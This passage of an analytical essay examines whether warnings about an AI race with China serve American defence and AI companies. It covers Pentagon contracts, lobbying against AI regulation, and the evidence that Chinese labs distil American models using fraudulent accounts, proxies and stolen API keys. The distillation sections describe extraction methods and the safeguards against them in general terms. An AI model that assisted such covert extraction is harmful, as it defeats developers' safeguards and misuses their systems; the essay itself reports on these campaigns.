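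AI companies still get only a small part of the budget. The $5.8 billion for the nine contractors is about 0.6 per cent of the Pentagon's nearly $1 trillion, and the five largest contractors received more than 25 times as much in an average year. But the Pentagon is expanding its use of AI. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth set out to turn the US military into an "AI-first" fighting force. That spring Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon has published few details, so outsiders can't yet say how much the companies will earn from these agreements.

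The companies want different things from the Pentagon. Palantir's revenue from defence contracts grew by an average of 50 per cent a year over the past decade, and military work made the company profitable. For Google, military work is a small part of a very large business. Phenomenal World (2026) suggests that Pentagon contracts are partly a response to AI's "profitability problem", which would make them more attractive to companies that have not yet found enough paying customers. Anthropic has made some of the most serious accusations against Chinese companies, but it has also had a public dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. That dispute would be odd if the company's warnings were meant to please a military customer.

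Newer defence companies may not need a bigger defence budget to profit. According to Common Dreams, Luckey told CNBC that the United States could perhaps defend itself better on half of what it spends if it stopped buying the "wrong things". Anduril would presumably make many of the things it bought instead. The company therefore has an interest in persuading the Pentagon that a war with China would require more drones and software, and fewer of the aircraft and ships that older contractors build. Warnings about Chinese technology help make that case, while general warnings about China might not.

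In *The Warfighters Pipeline*, a Hoover Institution paper sympathetic to defence start-ups, Berkenstock and Chung (2025) complain that far too many of them survive on research money and never win a large, lasting contract. Investors can still make money if they sell their shares while expectations are high, so a company's failure doesn't prove that nobody profited. But because many start-ups never win such contracts, an increase in venture capital reflects investors' hopes and is weak evidence of what the Pentagon has bought.

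In a 2024 paper for the Costs of War project, Roberto González predicts that Silicon Valley's habits will produce expensive military technology that is unreliable and unsafe, because investors want fast growth and start-ups sell products before they are finished. González told the Bulletin that the funding can keep growing "as long as we can be convinced, as taxpayers" to keep paying. According to Inkstick's *When Venture Capital Meets the Defense Industry*, Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI, believes that venture capital now influences how armed forces operate as well as what they buy.

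Ukraine's experience with American start-ups' drones, which turned out to be expensive, glitchy and hard to repair, gives González some support. Brenes and Hartung cite this against the start-ups, but they also note that the Ukrainians turned to more reliable drones made in China, which is close to what the hawks have been warning about.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is probably the best-documented example of this process. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to review the technology and recommend policies, and Schmidt became its chair. He was already advising the Pentagon, and had praised "other transaction" agreements to Congress that year. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that sued for the commission's records, reported that Schmidt's ethics disclosure form ran to 38 pages, when such forms rarely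 exceed a dozen, but the government withheld the contents. EPIC also objected that the commission had made its decisions largely in secret during its first year.

Schmidt kept investing in the meantime. In 2019 his venture capital firm helped raise $63 million for Rebellion Defense, a start-up selling AI to the military, and Responsible Statecraft lists him as a board member. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, cites a report that he put millions of dollars into more than half a dozen defence start-ups. In November 2019 the commission wrote in its interim report, as quoted by Quartz, that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China".

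The commission was influential, and boasted on Twitter that many of its recommendations had affected legislation almost immediately, according to EPIC. Schmidt, Work (the former deputy defence secretary and the commission's other leader) and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its efforts privately. A Schmidt family fund pays for the project, which has argued for competing with China and against AI regulation.

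Up to this point the case closely fits the critics' account. An investor in military AI led an official body that warned about China, and Congress acted on its advice. The evidence on profits fits less well. Rebellion reached a valuation of $1 billion, but its future depended on a contract for an AI tool to detect battlefield threats, and in 2023 it failed to get the money. Its chief executive resigned. Schmidt's other investments may have done better, but none of these accounts links a contract for any of them to a recommendation by the commission.

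The Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024) reports that, while Schmidt led the commission, his private foundation also put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds a Chinese investment group with many AI companies. The watchdog rightly presents this as a further conflict of interest. But someone trying to profit from American fear of China would be unwise to invest in Chinese AI, since tougher American policy could easily reduce the investment's value. The evidence is at least as consistent with a wealthy person investing in AI everywhere as with profiteering.

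CNBC found several more direct investments in AI start-ups during Schmidt's time as chair, but no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule. Congress had designed the commission as a group of industry advisers, and its members included the heads of Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. An expert CNBC interviewed still called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest". I see no contradiction, since a conflict of interest can be legal and still be bad for public trust.

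### What an interest can show

Defence and AI companies can profit from warnings about China even when those warnings are correct. But their financial interest affects how much the warnings should count as evidence of a threat.

Suppose you think there's a 30 per cent chance that China will overtake the United States in some military use of AI. A company that sells the remedy would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real, so its warning should leave your estimate unchanged. An expert with nothing to gain might issue the same warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger was real and 20 per cent of the time if it wasn't, so the expert's warning should raise your estimate to about 63 per cent. The company's interest makes its warning worthless as evidence, but gives you no reason to lower your estimate, unless you based it on similar companies' warnings.

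Interests matter most when we have to take somebody's word for something. A company's motives hardly matter once other people have checked its evidence, but they matter a great deal if it keeps the evidence to itself or might have published only the alarming part. They also matter when ten think tanks repeat a warning they all got from one contractor, because the ten warnings then count as a single piece of evidence.

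In the case of the theft allegations, for example, American AI companies hold most of the records that could show distillation, and they would benefit if the government acted against cheaper Chinese competitors. That is a good reason for someone independent to examine the records. But the companies' interest here is in selling AI to businesses and the public, and we learn very little about that from studies of arms makers and Pentagon contracts.

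Defenders of the warnings reply that many of them come from officials and scholars with nothing to sell. Work's concern about Chinese technology, for example, began inside the Pentagon. Hartung and Semler answer that senior officials often go easy on contractors because they hope to work for them later. This surely happens, but if a possible future job is enough to discredit an official, no official could count as disinterested, and the argument can't be tested. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman known for hawkish views on China, resigned and joined Palantir in 2024. Brenes and Hartung say that economic and ideological incentives coincide in his case, which seems fairer than saying that Palantir bought his opinions.

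If companies mostly hire and fund people who already believe in the danger, the public hears from them more often than from equally sincere people who disagree. Quincy's figures support this version of the argument better than the cruder one. From 2021 to 2024, 79 per cent of the think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organizations that took money from the largest contractors. A committee that hears mostly from such witnesses might think the evidence is stronger than it is because so many of them give the same warning.

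Companies can also lose money when Americans fear China. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, so Nvidia has a reason to play down the danger. An AI company that calls for a harder line may have to give up Chinese customers, although it may gain more by holding back Chinese competitors. Anyone who discounts Palantir's warnings because of its contracts should also discount Nvidia's reassurances because of its interest in sales to China.

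The critics have interests as well. Quincy's tracker counts money from governments and contractors but leaves out foundations and individual donors, including those that fund Quincy. Its authors say that counting everyone would have been too much work. They also say they want to expose an overly militarized foreign policy. The Bulletin's article on military technology ends with a disclosure that its author, Bernice Yeung, expects a payment from Anthropic under a copyright settlement. Neither fact makes the figures wrong, and checking the $5.8 billion would require adding up the contracts again.

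## The argument that the China race is used to block regulation

A technology company that sells nothing to the Pentagon can still profit from fear of China if that fear helps defeat a law the company dislikes. In April 2018 a news photographer photographed the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), had brought to a congressional hearing. They included a reply in case anyone proposed breaking up the company: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute quotes the notes in its 2023 survey of talk about the AI race, and in much of its writing on China it has tried to explain why such a reply works in Washington.

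An antitrust dispute normally sets a company against its customers and smaller rivals, and officials ask which outcome would be better for the public. Once officials regard the company as a strategic national asset, they see anything that weakens it as weakening the country and helping China. Opponents of a law then need to show only that it would burden a large American company, as most serious regulation does, rather than that it would do the public more harm than good. AI Now found this view of technology companies stated openly by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private organization that continues the work of Eric Schmidt's congressional commission. In 2022 the project called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore".

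The reasoning can fail at several points. For instance, breaking up Facebook might have helped American start-ups more than Chinese companies. President Biden's 2021 executive order on competition took roughly this view, saying the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and abroad. AI Now cites the order as a sign that the government hadn't fully accepted the industry's argument.

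### Antitrust, privacy and public money

AI Now first raised the subject in its 2019 annual report, which identified the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the "arms race" idea. The idea was already useful for opposing people who wanted slower development or stronger protections. The institute's 2021 essays on American narratives about Chinese technology added some evidence about China itself, including public arguments there over facial recognition. The 2023 survey examined the race argument in three areas of policy.

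The critics' main example from antitrust is a 2021 white paper from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. It warned that four antitrust bills threatened national security. One would have restricted mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals, and another might have forced companies to share data with foreign organizations. Twelve former senior security officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies.

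AI Now spends more time on these ties than on whether a law that binds only American companies would put them at a disadvantage. It does point out that China was getting tougher on its own giants, including Alibaba and Tencent. That is at odds with a 2019 suggestion by Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, that Chinese companies faced no similar pressure, but fining the companies doesn't contradict her actual prediction that they wouldn't be broken up. Some scholars also read the crackdown as the state reasserting control over private business. If so, it is weak evidence of how American antitrust law would affect innovation.

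The argument against privacy law depends on the belief that companies in China can do whatever they like with personal data. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill on similar grounds. AI Now answers with research on Chinese law, which by then included a growing set of data protection rules, while the United States still had no general federal privacy law. It accepts that Chinese state surveillance is well documented and that laws may not be enforced. China has since gone further, and Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* describes an extensive Chinese framework for regulating the risks of AI.

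The claim that China doesn't regulate AI is false, but lobbyists could drop it and still argue that American rules would cost developers more than Chinese rules do. To answer that argument, the critics would need an estimate of what each country's rules cost, and AI Now doesn't offer one.

Its third area, industrial policy, has a more complicated history. Schmidt's commission, which did much to spread the idea of a race, complained in its 2021 final report that a few large companies were absorbing too much of the country's AI talent. It called this a threat to American competitiveness, because start-ups could no longer afford the computing power to compete. One result was a plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers around the country access to computing power and data. AI Now told the planners that the government would end up renting the computers from the same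 few companies.

In this case, fear of China led to an argument against the biggest technology companies, which still stood to benefit because they owned the equipment. The case supports the claim that public spending on AI tends to reach the largest companies, whatever its original purpose, unless someone designs it otherwise, but it is hard to describe as a lobbying trick.

### From fending off laws to asking for help

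By 2025 the institute thought the argument had changed. In *Artificial Power*, AI Now's report on the state of the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the race has become a label for a set of industrial policies that help technology companies and shield them from scrutiny. According to the chapter that introduces the "AI arms race 2.0", industry at first used the race mostly as a reason for government not to act, citing it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and a broad AI accountability bill, but the race is now also a reason for government to help.

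The chapter dates the change to the Biden administration, not to Donald Trump's return. In 2024, a Biden national security memorandum recast the National AI Research Resource, which had begun partly as a remedy for concentration, as a way to improve national competitiveness. Companies framed their own requests in the same terms. OpenAI described broader rights to train on copyrighted work as a matter of national security. Seven years after Zuckerberg's notes, Google was preparing to argue that breaking it up would endanger national security. The AI Now Institute sees a risk that AI companies will become too strategically important to fail, as well as too big.

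A policy brief from the research institute Data & Society (2026) describes a Trump administration that reduces the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets for American AI and buys shares in important suppliers. It concludes that the problem is this heavy intervention on the industry's side, not deregulation. The claim that the China race blocks regulation therefore looks too narrow. A government that owns part of a company, or has staked its foreign policy on one, has its own reasons to regulate that company lightly, even if no lobbyist mentions China.

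### Adverts, websites and campaign money

Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, made a simpler version of the case in a 2024 article on AI executives and the need to "beat China". It reported that Meta had spent more than $85 million on a campaign against AI regulation through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose adverts called such regulation "pro-China legislation". That is more than twice what defence contractors are known to have given to 50 leading think tanks over five years. The article calls the spending "dark money", political spending whose source the public can't easily trace, and such figures are difficult to check. It also doesn't separate the money spent on AI adverts from the rest.

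Meta was an odd sponsor for these warnings. The same article criticizes the company for openly publishing its most advanced models, which let Chinese developers download them for free. If Meta had mainly been worried about helping China, it would presumably have changed that practice first.

The article also reports that the investor Marc Andreessen said officials who favoured regulating AI would change their position when he brought up China, and start saying that American companies needed to win. This is unusually direct evidence because an opponent of regulation is describing his own method and saying it works, though he may be exaggerating his influence.

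In 2026, Transformer published the fullest history of this lobbying. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, which traces how technology companies used the race to argue for military partnerships, export controls and looser regulation. The article relies mostly on companies' public statements and spending, such as adverts, testimony and submissions to government, and on interviews with China specialists.

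The argument's best example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm paid for a website where Californians could read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project ran television and Facebook adverts about the race, and its chief executive, Doug Kelly, warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

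Earlier adverts had said that regulation would help China by accident, but in 2026 Kelly went further and cast doubt on the people who propose it. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation, Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". This kind of claim is much harder to answer with evidence about what a bill would do.

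Ó hÉigeartaigh has drawn a stronger conclusion than the lobbying record alone supports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his judgement that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of China racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. An earlier paper of his, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes the real race to AGI as one mostly between American companies. The lobbying shows that companies found the story useful, but whether the story is false depends on China's plans and spending, for which Transformer has separate evidence.

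The history also has a selection problem, because even a long list of times companies mentioned China doesn't show how often the same companies talked about jobs, costs or start-ups. Responsible Statecraft concedes that opponents of SB 1047 made wide use of ordinary economic arguments, and says that appeals to national security work best in Washington. In a letter quoted by AI Now, eight Democratic members of Congress told California's governor that they were worried about "the innovation economy of California". The governor vetoed the bill, but the China argument was only one of several against it.

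Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity*, from August 2026, makes the socialist version of this argument. It starts from a backlash against Silicon Valley among voters of both parties, and describes the contest with China as a "convenient shield" against democratic control of the industry. Its opening example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 treatise *Situational Awareness* predicted a race with China to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund, which grew to $45 billion before it collapsed that summer. The example is vivid but weak, because the fund made its money from investments in chips, energy and data centres. The treatise helped to advertise Aschenbrenner's bet on a boom, but that has little to do with escaping regulation.

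### What lawmakers say

The lobbying matters only if lawmakers believe its argument, or at least repeat it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looked for evidence of this in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, sorting statements by witnesses and senators into recurring themes. Industry witnesses often brought up rivalry between nations and linked freedom to develop AI with American values. Several senators then made the same link. Because the study covers a defined series of hearings, it is less open to cherry-picking than a history built from memorable examples.

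However, its theme of "AI nationalism" is broad. It includes a plea from IBM's Christina Montgomery for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, but the quoted words are about innovation and don't mention China. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, mentioned China as a model to avoid. He seems to have meant that China has too much government control, while Zuckerberg had warned that it has too little. Both descriptions lead to the conclusion that America should regulate lightly, which suggests that the conclusion came before the descriptions.

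More recent statements are more direct. Before a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Lawfare quotes him alongside the head of a technology trade group, who appealed to the race to defend a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Congress rejected the ban. In September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) repeats the exchange from Reuters. It appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has its own reasons to object to Trump's answer, but the answer fits the critics' description of how the race is used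 against regulation.

None of this shows how Cruz or Trump came to hold these views. Both are Republicans who might oppose much of this regulation even if China had no AI industry. The China argument probably matters more with politicians who would otherwise support a bill, the group Andreessen claims to have persuaded.

### Different reasons to regulate

The critics agree that fear of China protects the industry, but they want different rules. The 2024 article in Responsible Statecraft calls for regulation because AI itself may be dangerous. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to regulate before it becomes part of the economy, when its dangers are still hard to see. On this view, the race argument does harm mainly by delaying regulation, because more companies come to depend on weak rules every year.

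AI Now is more interested in monopoly, privacy and harm to workers than in catastrophic risk, and it rejects the premise that companies are close to building AGI. It criticized the industry for fighting SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, but described the bill as narrow. It also argues that concern about catastrophic risk drew attention away from existing harms and gave companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI a role in setting safety standards.

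The disagreement affects how well each can answer the charge of helping China. If there is no AGI to win, then a law that slows American companies a little costs the country a little money, and AI Now can defend it like any other consumer protection. That answer gets weaker as AI gets more powerful. A writer who thinks AI may soon be extremely powerful has to explain why it's safer for American companies to slow down when Chinese companies might not. One answer could be that a careless American company is dangerous even if it wins. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Transformer quotes, and his colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar make this point by saying that AI itself is winning the race. Another answer could be to negotiate with China, which Transformer favours and which talk of a race makes harder.

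### Hawks who want rules

Some people who warn about China also want strict regulation, which is the most obvious difficulty for the critics' argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Export controls are also a form of regulation, and the AI Now Institute admits that they make the new arms race a "double-edged sword" for the industry. It reports that Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy about them.

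A critic could reply that Amodei is asking for rules that fall mainly on chipmakers and their Chinese customers. Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to Anthropic itself, and then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it wasn't certain. AI Now calls this waffling. Anthropic ended up closer to supporting the bill than opposing it, while Andreessen's firm paid for a website to stop it. Both warn about China, so you can't predict a company's position on a safety law from that warning alone.

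Concern about China can also lead to rules that bind AI companies. Someone who expects Chinese spies to copy model weights has good reason to require American companies to spend more on security. Responsible Statecraft quotes Helen Toner, who later testified at the Senate's hearing on Chinese theft, as saying that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about China shouldn't decide how America regulates AI. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on the leading American AI model, a step that the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* reported with disapproval. A government that treats a company as a strategic asset may restrict whom it can sell to as well as protect it from antitrust law.

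How much the United States can regulate AI without falling behind China depends partly on the size of its lead. *Regulate or Compete?*, published in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, argued that America could, for the time being, govern AI effectively and keep its lead. By the summer of 2026 the Heritage Foundation believed the lead had almost gone. It said two new Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, should jolt Americans out of their "fashionable AI fears", and credited American success in AI to decades of light regulation. If the lead is only a few weeks, a rule that delays American companies by a month matters more than it used to.

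But the Trump administration had accused Moonshot of copying an American model. If the accusation is right, lighter regulation wouldn't do much to restore the lead, since Moonshot could copy the next model too. A new rule requiring American companies to detect and stop the copying might do more. Anyone who believes most Chinese progress is theft therefore has a reason to want at least some rules, which gives people who use that progress as an argument against rules a reason to play down the theft.

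## The theft allegations and how the critics answer them

The public evidence that China takes American AI technology varies in strength. The strongest is a jury's verdict concerning an insider at Google, and the weakest is an office joke about Chinese spies inside American AI companies. Most of the accusations are about distillation, for which the evidence is stronger than the joke but weaker than the verdict. There is good evidence that Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale, but their accusers hold most of the records, and nobody has shown how much the practice has improved Chinese models.

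### Insiders, weights and chips

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential information from Google while working there in 2022 and 2023. As Toner told the Senate, it was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips. This is the only allegation in the dispute that has gone to trial, so its evidence is the best tested.

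The Chinese state's role in the case is less clear. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) says that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers and meant to pass the secrets to Chinese companies and the national AI programme. The paper comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials. Toner's shorter account mentions no intelligence officers, and neither account names a Chinese model that benefited.

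Mahmood expects many more such cases, partly because about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China, whose law requires citizens to help its intelligence services. But we can't infer from that law, or from one conviction, how many researchers have complied. CODEPINK's Megan Russell objects to this kind of suspicion, and the China Initiative showed how easily it leads to innocent people being accused.

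Model weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief would get a frontier model without the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Toner says the weights of the leading models take up several terabytes, which makes them hard but possible to smuggle out. Toner also lists past thefts. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company builds its technology, and in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Toner doesn't attribute either theft to China and lists no thefts of weights.

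Mahmood has no confirmed case either. The paper cites interviews by the firm Gladstone AI, in which researchers joked that their own company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. Insiders also reportedly believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. They know how good their employers' security is, so their opinion is some evidence, but Chinese theft of frontier weights remains a suspicion.

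The lack of a public case isn't very reassuring, because a company might not notice the theft or might keep quiet about it. But there is one indirect sign that Chinese AI companies don't have the weights. A company with a copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, could generate answers on its own computers and wouldn't need tens of thousands of false accounts to get them. Chinese spies might have the weights and not share them, but then the theft would do little to explain why Chinese companies' models are so good.

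The evidence for chip smuggling is mostly official statements. In February 2026 a senior American official said the government believed that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. But a Chinese model trained on advanced Nvidia chips isn't proof of smuggling, because Chinese companies have also used American chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The United States began to require licences for large-scale use of this kind only on 19 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

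### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported

The most detailed public evidence of distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. The company said three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than 1%.

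Anthropic also described what the laboratories asked for. DeepSeek had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a checklist, so that Claude could act as a judge in training DeepSeek's own model. It also asked for harmless ways of answering questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its model to steer conversations away from those subjects. MiniMax wanted coding skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

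Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and other account data to work out who was behind the accounts. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and found data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies, which Anthropic didn't name, had seen the same people using their systems. A false claim this specific would be risky because the researchers could deny it, but outsiders can't inspect the logs.

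Other American companies reported similar behaviour. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and had hidden their identity behind third-party services. Google's security researchers described attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. Just Security adds that, as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. The companies share an interest in stopping cheap Chinese competitors, but they also compete with each other, and reports from several of them are more convincing than a report from Anthropic alone.

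The numbers then grew quickly. In a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign it had found so far. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. Except for the figure in the June letter, the later figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which summarized the September disclosures.

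| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 28.8 million (22 April–5 June); over 151 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
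| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The periods differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. The two figures for Alibaba overlap, and the second is more than five times the first. Either Alibaba's use of Claude rose steeply after Anthropic had caught it, or the first count missed most of the traffic. Both possibilities suggest that Anthropic's defences were weak at the time.

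It's also hard to know how much a model learns from an exchange, which might be a single question or part of a long programming task. Anthropic noted in February that proxy services that resell access to Claude mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so any count depends on how well Anthropic can separate the two. The totals are good evidence of very heavy covert use but a poor measure of how much any Chinese model learned.

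Some details in the September report are harder to dismiss as ordinary commercial copying. According to Anthropic, the proxy services open accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys, the passwords that give a customer's software access to a model. Some laboratories paid resellers for records of other people's conversations with American models, which the resellers had often kept without permission. Others secretly sent their own users' questions to Claude and saved the answers for training.

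### What the government added

In April 2026 a White House memorandum warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. When the administration accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more cautious that week, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, Axios reported.

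Anthropic's own records give some support to the accusation against Moonshot. In September the company said one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It said it had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so the model was presumably Fable. It also counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July. This evidence supports the claim that a Chinese company was distilling Fable, but not the claim that Kimi K3 is simply a copy of it.

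The NSA, CISA and FBI then made the government's fullest statement in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. models and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also said Moonshot had used "significant" amounts of Fable data for Kimi K3.

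The agencies said only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns. The public evidence suggests that companies carry out distillation for their own commercial reasons and that the government doesn't stop them, though it probably could. People who speak of China stealing American AI often leave out this distinction.

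In their sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models that each company used and the skills it wanted, but don't say how they know. Some of the dates also don't fit. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. They may have meant later versions of V3, but both American models still came out after the period the agencies give.

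The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so nobody needs a false account to learn from it. These look like mistakes made in haste, and they don't show that the main accusation is wrong. The NSA may well have intelligence that it can't publish, but readers have to judge the agencies by the claims they can check, and some of those are wrong or misleading.

### How much distillation can transfer

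A developer can't steal a whole model through distillation. Toner explained to the Senate that distillation works only as part of a longer training process, mainly to produce data. A developer might give Claude thousands of programming problems, keep the solutions that work and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it on and engineers who know how to use the data. Distillation can speed up some stages of this work and let the developer skip others.

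Toner concluded that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, and that they probably gain something by it, or they wouldn't go to so much trouble. But Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely behind American ones. This is quite different from the agencies' "critical core". The agencies reached their judgement five months later, when Anthropic had reported much more activity, but they inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and a company can put a lot of effort into something that helps it only a little.

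Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, uses the February figures to argue against distillation as the explanation for Chinese success. If it were the explanation, the heaviest users of Claude should be the most successful, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's best models and used Claude far less than MiniMax did. But Anthropic could count only the use of its own models, and OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's. The argument has also weakened since Sokhansanj made it. Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, which suggests that DeepSeek, at least, thought it had something to gain from distilling more.

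Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that its new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A month later The Business Times carried a report that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that's right, at least one important Chinese company had come to depend on American models enough that losing them disrupted its schedule.

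The same company, Z.ai, had just released GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. This is the company's own claim, but engineers who lose a cheap source of data would be expected to look for more efficient designs. The episode therefore offers some support both to people who think distillation matters and to people who think Chinese engineers are inventive, and both may be right.

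If the safeguards against distillation hold, Chinese releases over the next year should show more clearly how much Chinese labs depended on it. A widening gap with American models would suggest that much of their progress had come from distillation. But the new American restrictions on overseas computing began in the same month as Z.ai's delay. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it may be very hard to tell whether the safeguards or the computing restrictions were responsible.

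### The hawks' strongest case

The House Select Committee, the America First Policy Institute and the Schmidt-funded Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) are among the most prominent advocates of taking the allegations very seriously. Their case doesn't depend on any single company's records.

Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood argues that such a regular delay looks more like a cycle in which Americans release a model and Chinese companies distil it and release an imitation than like independent invention. The House Select Committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1 and V3. Mahmood points out that DeepSeek's model often told users it was ChatGPT.

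Another concern is who ends up with the abilities. Just Security refers to dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems that use DeepSeek's models. Anyone else can download the many Chinese open-weight models, which may lack the safeguards that American developers put on their own. On this view, even a modest gain from distillation could matter a great deal, because the Chinese military gets some of the benefit of American research for almost nothing.

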